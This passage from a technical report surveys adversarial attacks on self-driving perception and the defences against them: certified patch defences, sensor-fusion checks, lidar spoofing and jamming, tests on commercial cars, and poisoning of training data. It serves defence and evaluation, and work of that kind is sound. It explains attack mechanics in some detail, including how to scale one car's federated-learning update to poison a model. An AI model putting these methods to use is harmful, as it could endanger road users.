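AdROD addresses patches that stop a car from recognising a stop sign, but neither of its modes protects against appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that do not exist. Its final step keeps objects that only the original detector reports, so a false stop sign that fools this detector remains in the output and could make the car brake. Keeping boxes on which the detectors disagree could also preserve false objects. Wu and colleagues exclude attackers who can alter the digital image stream, and they designed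 AdROD only for models that draw boxes around objects. An end-to-end driving model without such boxes would need a different way to combine the results.

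## Defences that come with a mathematical proof

AdROD and the filters stop many attacks in tests, but a new patch may still get past them. Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the model's output on a given input. How well such a proof protects a driver depends on which attacks the set includes.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate proves that a model's output for a particular input will stay the same under every change in a defined set. For example, it might prove that a model will still label a particular photograph "stop sign" after an attacker adds any square patch covering no more than 2% of the image. Each photograph needs its own certificate. For changes within the set, the proof holds even against an attacker who knows the model and the defence, because it does not depend on how the attacker chose the change.

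Developers check for certificates on test images whose correct labels they know, then report the share with certificates as the certified accuracy. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes this figure as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If 62 of 100 test images have certificates, no attack in the set can reduce accuracy on those 100 images below 62%. The other 38 have no proof, although an attack may still fail on some of them.

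On the road, the correct label is unknown and the image may already contain a patch. Certified accuracy is therefore only an estimate of how often the model will be right on images similar to those in the test set, not a guarantee that it will read a particular sign correctly.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to a classifier's input and takes a majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) sets out the procedure:

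1. Train the classifier on images with random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Make many copies of a new image, each with different noise of the same strength.
3. Classify every copy and choose the most common label.
4. From that label's share of the votes, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of its true probability.
5. If p is above 0.5, output the label with a certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

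The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The certificate covers every change of length less than R to the image. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

The formula follows from how much the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered one. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so after a small change the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R.

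With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of length 0.5 would leave the label with at least 91% of the votes on average.

A sticker is a much larger change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a sticker changes 5% of them by 0.5 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, its length is

√(7,526 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

That is 37 times the certified radius. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of 0.5 to at most five values, which is fewer than two pixels. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, the certificate covers a change of less than one step out of 255 in each value.

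Stronger noise cannot close this gap, because certifying a change of length 43 at p = 0.99 would require a σ of nearly 19, and that much noise would obscure the picture. Better mathematics won't help much either, because *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities alone.

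The method is also slow because it must classify many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With only 100 copies and the same chance of error, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 could not exceed 0.75, even if every copy received the same label.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) randomises the model's weights as well as its input. For road signs, however, certificates designed for patches are more useful.

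### How PatchCleanser removes a patch it cannot find

An attacker can change the pixels within a patch as much as they like, but the patch covers only part of the image. If the defence blacks out that part, the attacker has no influence left. However, the defence does not know where the patch is.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this by trying masks all over the image. The masks must be large enough, and close enough together, for at least one to cover the whole patch wherever it is. Along each side of the image, this requires

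mask width ≥ patch width + step between masks − 1

For a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, a step of 33 pixels requires masks 64 pixels wide. Six positions in each direction then give 36 masks. The defence uses them as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each masked image that produced a minority label and add every one of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all the resulting labels agree, output that label.
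3. If no minority label passes this test, output the majority label.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose a stop sign meets this condition and an attacker then adds a patch to make the model label it "speed limit". One of the masks, M, covers the patch completely.

The defence cannot output "speed limit" in step 1, because the image with mask M still produces "stop sign". It cannot do so in step 2 either, because any image labelled "speed limit" has a first mask other than M. Adding M as the second mask removes the patch and produces "stop sign", which breaks the agreement. In step 3, "speed limit" would need the majority, which would make "stop sign" a minority label. But the image with mask M would then have passed step 2, because the patch is gone and the classifier has already labelled the picture correctly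 under every second mask. The defence must therefore output "stop sign", whatever the patch looks like.

### What PatchCleanser presupposes and achieves

The proof holds wherever the patch is, but the designer has to state the patch's maximum size, its shape and the number of patches. On a stop sign 75 cm wide that fills the image, a square patch covering 2% of the image is about 11 cm wide. The guarantee does not cover a larger sticker, or a second one unless the designer has allowed for it. Allowing for two patches means trying more than 600 pairs of masks in the first round instead of 36 single masks.

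Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on a simpler subset with ten. The table gives the results for their best classifier. The rows for two patches and for any rectangle come from a sample of 500 images.

| Patches | Certified accuracy, 1,000 classes | Certified accuracy, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% | 96.4% |
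| One square, 3% | 59.0% | 95.3% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% | 89.2% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% |

In the 2% test with 1,000 classes, clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. The best earlier defence certified only 26.0% of the images against the same patch. The gap between the two columns suggests that certification is easier when there are fewer and more distinct classes. Many speed limit signs differ by a single digit, which a mask can cover, so certification has to be measured separately for a sign recogniser.

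These results are from 2021, but the method is still in use. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for images with a single label and extends it to classifiers that label several kinds of object in one image.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 m. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified only 44.3% of images. To reduce computing time, *PatchCURE* (2023) also allows masks on the network's intermediate results, so the early layers do not have to process every masked image.

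A defence that raises an alarm instead of recovering the right label is easier to certify. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, achieved up to 74.3% in this way. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep triggering the alarm, which is a drawback in a car with no human driver to take over.

PatchCleanser protects only classifiers. If a sign reader first detects the sign and then classifies the cropped image, an attacker can still target the detector.

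### ObjectSeeker and hidden objects

An object detector needs a different approach, because one image can contain many objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked images in addition to the original.

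Any line that does not cross the patch has the whole patch on one side. When the program blacks out that side, the attacker cannot affect what the detector finds on the other side. If enough of a pedestrian remains visible there, the detector will find the pedestrian. The program does not have to estimate the patch's size or shape, although the certificate still has to specify both.

The program then removes duplicates. It discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the full image, and merges similar boxes among the rest. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a misleading box in the full image, so the proof has to limit the damage:

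share of the object still covered > (0.6 × area of the masked box − part of that box outside the object) / area of the object

If the object has an area of 100 and the masked box has an area of 50, of which 10 lies outside the object, the result is (30 − 10)/100 = 20%, so the final output is certain to include a box that covers more than 20% of the object.

The published rates use a weaker condition, which requires only that a box with the right label cover some part of the object. Even a box as large as the whole image would count. That may be enough for detecting a stop sign ahead, but a car steering round a cyclist needs the cyclist's position.

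The certificate does not cover appearing attacks, which add false objects to what the detector reports. A patch that the detector mistakes for a stop sign can remain visible in many of the masked images, and the program keeps the boxes it finds there. Xiang and colleagues leave defending against these attacks to future work.

### Why patches on the object weaken the guarantee

The next table shows the share of objects with a certificate against one square patch covering 1% of the image. A "far" patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width. KITTI contains driving scenes, while VOC, like COCO, is a general collection of photographs.

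| Collection | Far from the object | Close to it | Overlapping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker therefore offers much more protection against a poster beside the road than against a patch on a pedestrian's coat. On KITTI, DetectorGuard, the only earlier defence of this kind, certified 24.2%, 8.3% and 0.7%, and its guarantee did not cover the object's label. ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on clean KITTI images only from 93.2 to 92.9.

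A patch on the object weakens the guarantee because any mask that removes the patch also removes part of the object. Suppose a stop sign is 100 pixels wide and has a patch 40 pixels wide in the middle. A vertical line that avoids the patch leaves at most 30 pixels of the sign on the visible side, and the detector has to recognise the sign from that strip. In an image 1,240 pixels wide, the lines are 40 pixels apart, so the strip will often be narrower still.

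In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, which can cover them completely and leave nothing to recognise. Distant road signs have the same problem. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide appears 50 pixels wide at 15 m. A square patch covering 1% of a 1,240 by 375 pixel image is 68 pixels wide, so it would hide the whole sign. The figure of 10.3% may therefore be too pessimistic for small stickers, and a carmaker should repeat the certification with patches sized in proportion to the sign.

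Tests with actual attacks confirm the weakness. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of defences, ObjectSeeker reduced the success rate of the SysAdv patch on stop signs only from 72.8% to 65.1%. The rate for the fixed patch on cars stayed at 91.3%. These results do not contradict the proof, since objects without a certificate have no guarantee. The test was also stricter, because it counted a badly placed box as a successful attack.

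Two patches are even harder to defend against. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images, using pairs of masks. The rates were 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for overlapping ones. To save time, they checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates, not a full proof.

### The cost in a moving car

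ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as the plain detector in the tests by Wu and colleagues. If the ratio is the same on the Jetson computer, where the plain detector ran at 66.9 frames a second, ObjectSeeker needs

96.6 / 66.9 ≈ 1.4 seconds per frame

At 50 km/h (31 mph), a car travels 20 m in that time, more than it needs to stop when braking hard. Apollo's tracker needs four detections in a row, so it would not start tracking the sign until the car had travelled 60 m from the first detection.

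Xiang and colleagues cut the delay to 40 milliseconds per image by using ten lines in each direction, smaller images and eight workstation graphics cards, but few cars could spare that much computing power for one camera. Shrinking the images lowered the certified rate for far patches on VOC only slightly, from 58.8% to 58.4%. The researchers also suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some frames, but the detector would then have no certified protection on the others.

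### Certificates for lidar, lanes and training data

The same kind of proof can apply to other models if the designer redefines the set of inputs and the output. For lidar, the set might contain every scan with up to a stated number of false points. A lane finder outputs a curve, so its certificate would have to prove a limit on how far an attack can move the curve.

For poisoning, the proof covers a set of altered training datasets. A developer could split the training images into 100 groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at each image, then train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. Each poisoned image can affect only one model. If 70 models vote "stop sign" and 30 vote "speed limit", 19 added images can at worst change the vote to 51 against 49, so the label is certain to remain "stop sign".

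This protection has drawbacks, since each model learns from only a hundredth of the data and the car has to run all of them. It also covers only small amounts of poisoning. A dishonest labelling firm could corrupt thousands of images, far more than the 19 in this example.

### Why a narrow proof can still be worth having

A certificate for one small patch does not cover a flashing lamp that changes the whole image, or tape over the lens. A carmaker might reasonably prefer a defence that has no proof but weakens more kinds of attack. In tests by Wu and colleagues, AdROD and adversarial training both did far better than ObjectSeeker on stop signs. Both also run much faster.

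The argument for certificates is that they remain valid when attackers improve. The SAC filter worked in its developers' tests, but a later attack bypassed it. An attacker can defeat PatchCleanser on an image it has certified only by breaking one of the stated conditions, for example by using a larger patch. The certificate covers any patch content, including printed words, natural-looking pictures and patterns that no printer could reproduce, so the maker does not have to predict the attacker's next design.

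Certificates best suit the labelling step of a sign reader, which works on a picture cropped to the sign. A sticker covers about the same share of that picture throughout the vehicle's approach, whereas the area it covers in the full camera image quadruples each time the distance halves and soon exceeds any fixed limit. The maker can therefore state the limit as a share of the sign, and an inspector can check with a ruler whether a sticker is within it.

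## Checking the model against other sensors, earlier frames and maps

Filters and certificates work on one camera image at a time, but a car can usually also check that image against other sensors, recent frames and sometimes a map. If the camera model detects an empty road where the lidar measures a solid object, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. This check does not depend on what a patch looks like, but it only works if the second source is still right when the attack causes an error in the first.

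### What each sensor can confirm

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses:

distance = speed of light × time until the echo returns / 2

A lidar echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from an object 15 m away. The lidar unit repeats this measurement at many angles and collects the results in a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching. The table combines descriptions from *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, and Kim and Kaur's *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024).

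| Sensor | What it can confirm | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | What a sign says, the colour of a traffic light, lane markings, the type of object | Distance, which it can only infer, and low light |
| Lidar | That something solid stands at a certain place, and its shape | Lettering and colour, transparent or absorbing surfaces, heavy rain, fog and snow |
| Radar | That something is there and how fast it is moving, even in fog and rain | Fine shape and exact direction |

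Lidar cannot read a sign, so it can only confirm that a board stands where the camera detects one. This check would expose a false sign injected into the camera's data, but not one printed on a poster. A second sensor therefore gives little protection to stop-sign recognition, but much more to the detection of pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles.

A missing lidar return is also weak evidence that the road is clear. Kim and Kaur point out that lidar registers no object when a surface absorbs the signal or the object is out of range. A careful designer would count the road as clear only if the lidar gets a return from the road surface beyond the place where the camera detects an object.

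### How a car combines the answers

In late fusion, each sensor has its own model, and a program compares their results. It projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and calculates

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

The program treats two boxes as the same object if their overlap, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels the overlap is 0.33, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would treat them as two objects.

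In early fusion, one network receives data from both sensors and produces a single answer. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, note that combining the data more deeply can make detection more accurate, while the fixed matching rules used in late fusion are easier to inspect and to extend with safety rules. Late fusion also gives defenders separate answers from the camera and lidar, so they can see when the two disagree.

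### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose an attacked object escapes the camera in 20% of frames and the lidar in 10%. A car that reacts when either sensor reports the object misses it only if both fail. If the failures are independent, this happens in

0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of frames

If one object causes both failures, they may happen in the same frames. The car could then miss the object in up to 10% of frames, because the lidar still finds it in the other 90%.

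If the attacker instead creates false objects with the same success rates, a car that reacts to either sensor is fooled in 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of frames, because fooling one sensor is enough. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces this to 2%, but the car then misses a hidden object in 28% of frames. A fusion rule that makes either hiding or appearing attacks harder therefore makes the other type easier.

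| Rule for reporting an object | Hidden object missed, independent failures | Hidden object missed, worst case | False object reported, independent failures | False object reported, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Camera or lidar | 2% | 10% | 28% | 30% |
| Camera and lidar | 28% | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| Two out of camera, lidar and radar | 4.6% | 20% | 4.6% | 20% |

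The last row assumes that the attack fools the radar in 10% of frames. Its worst case occurs when the lidar and radar fail in different frames and the camera fails in all of them.

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is a reasonable compromise if their failures are close to independent. A designer can also make the car slow down gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when two do. A false object then delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing a rear-end collision, but the car also slows only gently for a real obstacle that only one sensor detects.

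The same calculation applies to any pair of defences. If a filter lets 20% of attacks through and an attack detector misses 30%, 6% get past both when the failures are independent, but up to 20% do when the same attacks defeat both. A supplier who multiplies the two failure rates should therefore show that the failures are independent.

### One object that misleads several sensors

Cao and colleagues challenged the assumption that at least one sensor will be right. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects lidar, so they changed the object's shape. Dents and bumps move the points lidar measures and alter the shading in the camera image. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface step by step until detection failed in both simulated sensors. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken.

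Attacks using three types of object succeeded more than 91% of the time in tests on 100 recorded driving scenes with the fusion software of Baidu Apollo and Autoware. An object designed for one fusion algorithm also worked against another in about 75% of cases.

The researchers then printed the objects. One went undetected in 107 of 108 frames recorded from a vehicle carrying a lidar. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the object went undetected by both at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

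Redundancy offers little protection against an object like this, because it helps only when at least one sensor has a low failure rate, and the attacker has raised both rates. If an object escapes each of two sensors in 95% of frames, it escapes both at once in at least 90%, whether or not the failures are independent.

These results are limited because the attacker knew the fusion algorithm in full, the physical test with both sensors was at miniature scale, and the collisions happened in simulation. Apollo and Autoware may also have changed in the five years since. An emergency braking system that uses radar could still stop the car, but Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such systems failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

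Adding radar to cameras and lidar does not rule out an attack on all three sensors at once. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes an object designed to fool all of them. It has smooth metal surfaces that deflect radar waves, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with lidar. The object needs no power and does not have to be synchronised with the car.

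### Attacks through a single sensor

An attacker may not have to fool every sensor if the car combines them in one network. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) demonstrates attacks through the camera alone, including a patch on a vehicle that made a fused model miss that vehicle. Lidar-only models usually detect objects in three dimensions better than camera-only ones, but the lidar data did not outweigh the corrupted image. The patch left the lidar measurements unaltered, but the network had learnt to interpret them together with the image. A separate lidar model, running beside the fused one, would produce detections that the patch could not influence.

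Late fusion has a different weakness. In the "frustum attack", described in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, the attacker adds false lidar points that remain consistent with the camera image. A camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance, so false points in the same direction as a real car can seem to belong to it. According to *Navigating Threats*, the original study tested eight perception algorithms, including some that fuse camera and lidar data.

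The overlap formula shows how much freedom this leaves. The width and height of a car's box are both inversely proportional to distance. If the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the overlap is therefore

(shorter distance / longer distance)²

With a threshold of 0.5 and a real car 30 m ahead, the program would accept a lidar box for a car of the same size anywhere between about 21 and 42 m away. A box at 21 m could make the vehicle behind brake too early, and one at 42 m could make it brake too late. Comparing the lidar distance with radar, or with the distance in the previous frame, would narrow the range.

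Researchers have studied fusion far less than single sensors. In the review, only 6 of the 48 studies attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen included defences designed for several sensors or for fusion, but the review found that such defences were often recommended without tests, especially against coordinated attacks on several sensors. A supplier's claim that a second sensor will catch an attack is therefore a hypothesis until someone has tested it on that fusion system.

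### Lidar spoofing and newer units

In lidar spoofing, an attacker fires laser pulses at the unit so that it records points where nothing stands. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the unit accepts these pulses because they arrive in the same way as real echoes. Older units were easier to spoof because they fired in a fixed sequence. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack on one of these, the Velodyne VLP-16, using a laser that fired every 2.3 microseconds to match the unit's own rate. The equipment in the previous attack could fire only once every 100 microseconds. By timing the pulses, the attacker could choose where the false points appeared.

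Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other, but these features also hinder spoofing. If a lidar shifts each pulse randomly by up to 1 microsecond, false echoes sent at fixed times scatter across 150 m and no longer form the shape of a car. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) recommends such units as an effective defence against false points and acknowledges that its own attack may work less well on them.

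Random timing and fingerprints do much less against jamming, in which the attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses. One pulse every 200 nanoseconds produces a false echo every 30 m of range no matter when the lidar fires, so the attacker does not need to know the timing. The real echo is lost among the false ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites research in which neither defence prevented serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full signal that the receiver records instead of from the points computed from that signal.

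The two findings are compatible. A car with a newer lidar is harder to fool with a fake obstacle, but an attacker may still be able to hide a real one.

Hardware designers are also working on the second problem. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip that randomly changes its fingerprint for every shot. The paper assumes that an attacker knows the design and can send pulses of any timing and strength, but cannot predict the random values. It notes that adapted attacks still work against units that rely on timing fingerprints alone. Even a good fingerprint helps against jamming only if the receiver can still detect the real echo.

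Jamming is hard for an attacker to hide because it scrambles the lidar's point cloud. A fusion program can compare the cloud with the previous scan, treat the lidar as faulty and slow the car while relying on the camera and radar. But if the program interprets the missing points as a clear road, the attack succeeds.

### Six cameras are not six independent checks

Some cars use several cameras and no lidar. Their software merges the images into a bird's-eye view, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings from above, and finds vehicles in that grid. In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues published a camouflage that covers the whole vehicle, so every camera that can see the vehicle records the same pattern.

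The researchers designed the pattern by simulating each scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without it. They measured

difference = |grid with the car − grid without the car|

and changed the pattern to make this difference as small as possible, so that the grid looked as if the car were not there. A vehicle occupies only about 3% of the grid, and when the researchers used the whole grid the attack hardly worked. They therefore counted only the region within 15 m and 15 degrees of the car's true position.

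In simulation with six cameras, the pattern lowered the average precision for vehicles from 0.618 to 0.191 on the model they designed it for, and from 0.721 to 0.285 on another model. For the physical test, they wrapped a full-size Audi in the pattern and photographed it from 150 positions with a six-camera rig. The attack success rate was 49.6% on the original model and between 42.1% and 64.4% on three others. These figures measure detection in recorded images, not collisions.

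Extra cameras greatly increase protection only if they fail for different reasons, such as when somebody puts tape over one lens. Compressing the images did not help either, and strong JPEG compression lowered average precision under attack further, to 0.113. The study did not include a lidar, which would probably still detect the wrapped car because the wrap changes the car's colours and not its shape.

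### Published attacks on four commercial cars

A check against earlier frames needs no extra sensor. A tracker such as Apollo's already fills in short gaps in detection, and AdROD uses sudden disappearances to decide when to run its extra detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues found a longer-lasting sign memory in production cars while testing published attacks.

The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, giving five functions to test. The researchers chose the three hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world against models unknown to the attacker: RP2, FTE and SIB. No code was available, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers with advice from the original researchers. They designed each attack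 on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had reached 89.8% in its own paper, failed in every run.

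Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, which the researchers call C2. One used RP2 and the other SIB, and each succeeded in three runs out of three, although their original papers reported success rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%. A particular car can therefore be easy to fool even when the average success rate across cars is low. The researchers informed the manufacturers and did not publish which car was which.

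With only three runs per combination, an attack that works in 63% of runs would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, including one added to keep the tested cars anonymous, and assumes that every car from a brand uses the same system.

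### How cars remember signs

To test whether the cars remembered signs, the researchers parked each one in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, and kept it in memory until they had passed its position. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

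A hiding attack then has to succeed at every moment when the car could memorise the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues express this in two formulas:

hiding success per pass = product over all segments of h^(d / (n × v × t))

appearing success per pass = 1 − product over all segments of (1 − a)^(d / (n × v × t))

Here d is the distance over which the camera can detect the sign, divided into n equal segments. In each segment, h is the share of frames in which the hiding attack succeeds, and a is the same share for the appearing attack. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, so it has d / (v × t) separate chances to do so.

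At 30 mph, a car covers 30 m in about 2.2 seconds. If it memorises a sign in 0.22 seconds, it has ten chances. A hiding attack that succeeds at each of them with a probability of 90% gets through all ten in

0.9¹⁰ = 35% of passes

An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment creates a false sign in

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of passes

The attack that looks nine times weaker frame by frame is nearly twice as successful over a whole approach.

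The researchers applied the formulas to stop-sign attacks that they had printed and measured outdoors, averaging over common speeds and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. Even when the attacker knew the detector, RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of passes, FTE in 47.5% of frames but 5.2% of passes, and SIB in 87.1% of frames but 45.1% of passes. SIB's appearing attack succeeded about a third as often as its hiding attack in individual frames, but it succeeded in 87.6% of passes.

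Memory also affects how much other defences contribute. In the example with ten chances, a filter that stops 30% of otherwise successful attacks at each chance cuts the hiding attack's success rate from 35% of passes to 1% (0.63¹⁰), but the appearing attack's only from 65% to 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

A designer could make false signs harder to plant by having the system store a sign only after detecting it at three of the ten moments. The appearing attack would then succeed in 7% of passes instead of 65%, but the hiding attack would succeed in 93% instead of 35%. Rules for fusing sensors involve the same trade-off.

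All these examples assume that the moments are independent, but real frames are not. The car sees the same patch in the same light, and one frame differs little from the next. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. If an attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of passes and the appearing attack in 10%, the same as with no memory. Dividing the approach into segments accounts for distance, but not for a cloud or shadow that affects a whole pass.

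The assumed memory time matters just as much. With RP2's measured rates and a speed of 30 mph, the hiding formula gives a success rate of 15% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and 0.02% if it needs 0.22 seconds. Anyone using the formula for a particular car should measure this time first.

### Maps and their age

A map that lists stop signs could supply one that the camera misses, which makes it one of the few checks that help when a sticker hides a sign. Maps do not explain the results on the four cars, because the signs stood temporarily on a car park roof and no map could have contained them. The researchers also found no evidence that the tested brands combined the camera with other sources.

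Maps go out of date. If a car stops whenever either the map or the camera shows a stop sign, it will stop at junctions where the authorities have removed one. If it stops only when both show one, it will ignore new signs and temporary ones at roadworks. When the two disagree about a stop sign, it is usually safer for the car to slow down and report the location to the map's operator, who can compare reports from other cars.

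A map check also depends on an accurate estimate of the car's position. *D-SLAMSpoof* uses false lidar points to cause sudden errors in that estimate. An error of 20 m can place the car past a junction it has not yet reached, and the map would then show no stop sign ahead. Comparing the estimate with satellite positioning and wheel speed would reveal a sudden jump, though attackers can interfere with satellite signals too.

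### Are cars safer than the papers suggest?

One reading of the four-car test is that cars on sale are much safer than academic results imply. The researchers chose the attacks most likely to transfer, and nearly all of them failed. Memory is a plausible reason, since it lowers the calculated success of hiding attacks even when the attacker knows the detector.

The second possible explanation is that the attacks failed because they were not designed for these cars. The researchers developed them using two public detectors and did not adjust them after seeing how a car responded. An attacker who buys the car can make such adjustments, at least slowly, by watching the dashboard.

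Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. C1 was the only car without it, yet C1 resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The only car fooled was C2, which has a memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory a potential major factor and do not determine the other causes.

The low speed may also have made the cars look safer. By the researchers' formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to memorise a sign as one at 30 mph. The hiding attack that succeeds in 35% of passes when the car has ten chances would succeed in 0.2% when it has sixty.

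The test also left out appearing attacks, which make a system detect a false sign. Memory makes these attacks easier. A later paper, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, reports an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests. That figure alone does not show how often a production car would store a false sign, but it is a reason not to assume that the reassuring result for hidden signs also applies to false ones.

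The second reading fits the evidence better if the attacker can study the car. The first holds for someone who prints a published patch and sticks it on a sign, since that person will probably fail against most of the tested cars. A fleet operator cannot tell from the published results whether its own cars resemble C1 or C2. It would have to ask the manufacturer, or repeat the test at normal road speed with both hidden and false signs.

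## Keeping out poisoned data and finding backdoors

A poisoned training set can affect every car that runs the model, whereas a sticker on a stop sign affects only the cars that pass it. A second sensor or a map may limit the damage once the cars are on the road. A carmaker can also act earlier, by controlling what goes into the training data and searching the finished model for a backdoor.

### Where an outsider can insert something

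Many parties handle training data between its recording on the road and its use in a model. The table covers the stages from recording to updates, as well as models that a carmaker buys or trains jointly.

| Stage | What someone could insert | Who has the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Recording by test cars or the fleet | Objects placed in front of the cameras | Anyone at the roadside |
| Upload and storage | Added, altered or deleted files | Someone who intercepts the connection or breaks into the storage |
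| Purchase or download of data | Altered images or labels | The seller, or a contributor to a public dataset |
| Labelling | Wrong labels | Staff of the labelling firm |
| Purchase or download of a pre-trained model | A finished backdoor | The model's maker |
| Learning spread across vehicles | Manipulated changes to the model | Anyone who controls a participating car |
| Updates | Any of the above | The same people, each time the maker retrains |

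*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists similar routes, including interception of the data while the vehicle is still collecting it.

Poison can also spread when developers enlarge a dataset with artificial examples based on the real ones. Developers often do this, and it tends to make poisoning less likely to succeed. Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud Public Datasets*, enlarged poisoned lidar datasets with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce new examples resembling those it was trained on. The poison survived, spread into the new point clouds and affected classifiers' decisions.

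In learning spread across vehicles, known as federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings. It sends only the changes in the parameters to a server, which averages them:

new model = old model + sum of all cars' changes / number of cars

When a server averages model changes from 1,000 cars, an attacker can cancel out the averaging by multiplying one car's change by 1,000. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each change, but an attacker who controls 50 of the cars still has 5% of the influence. The recordings stay in the cars, so the carmaker has no images to audit. Some privacy schemes also hide the individual changes from the server, so it cannot look for suspicious ones.

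### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

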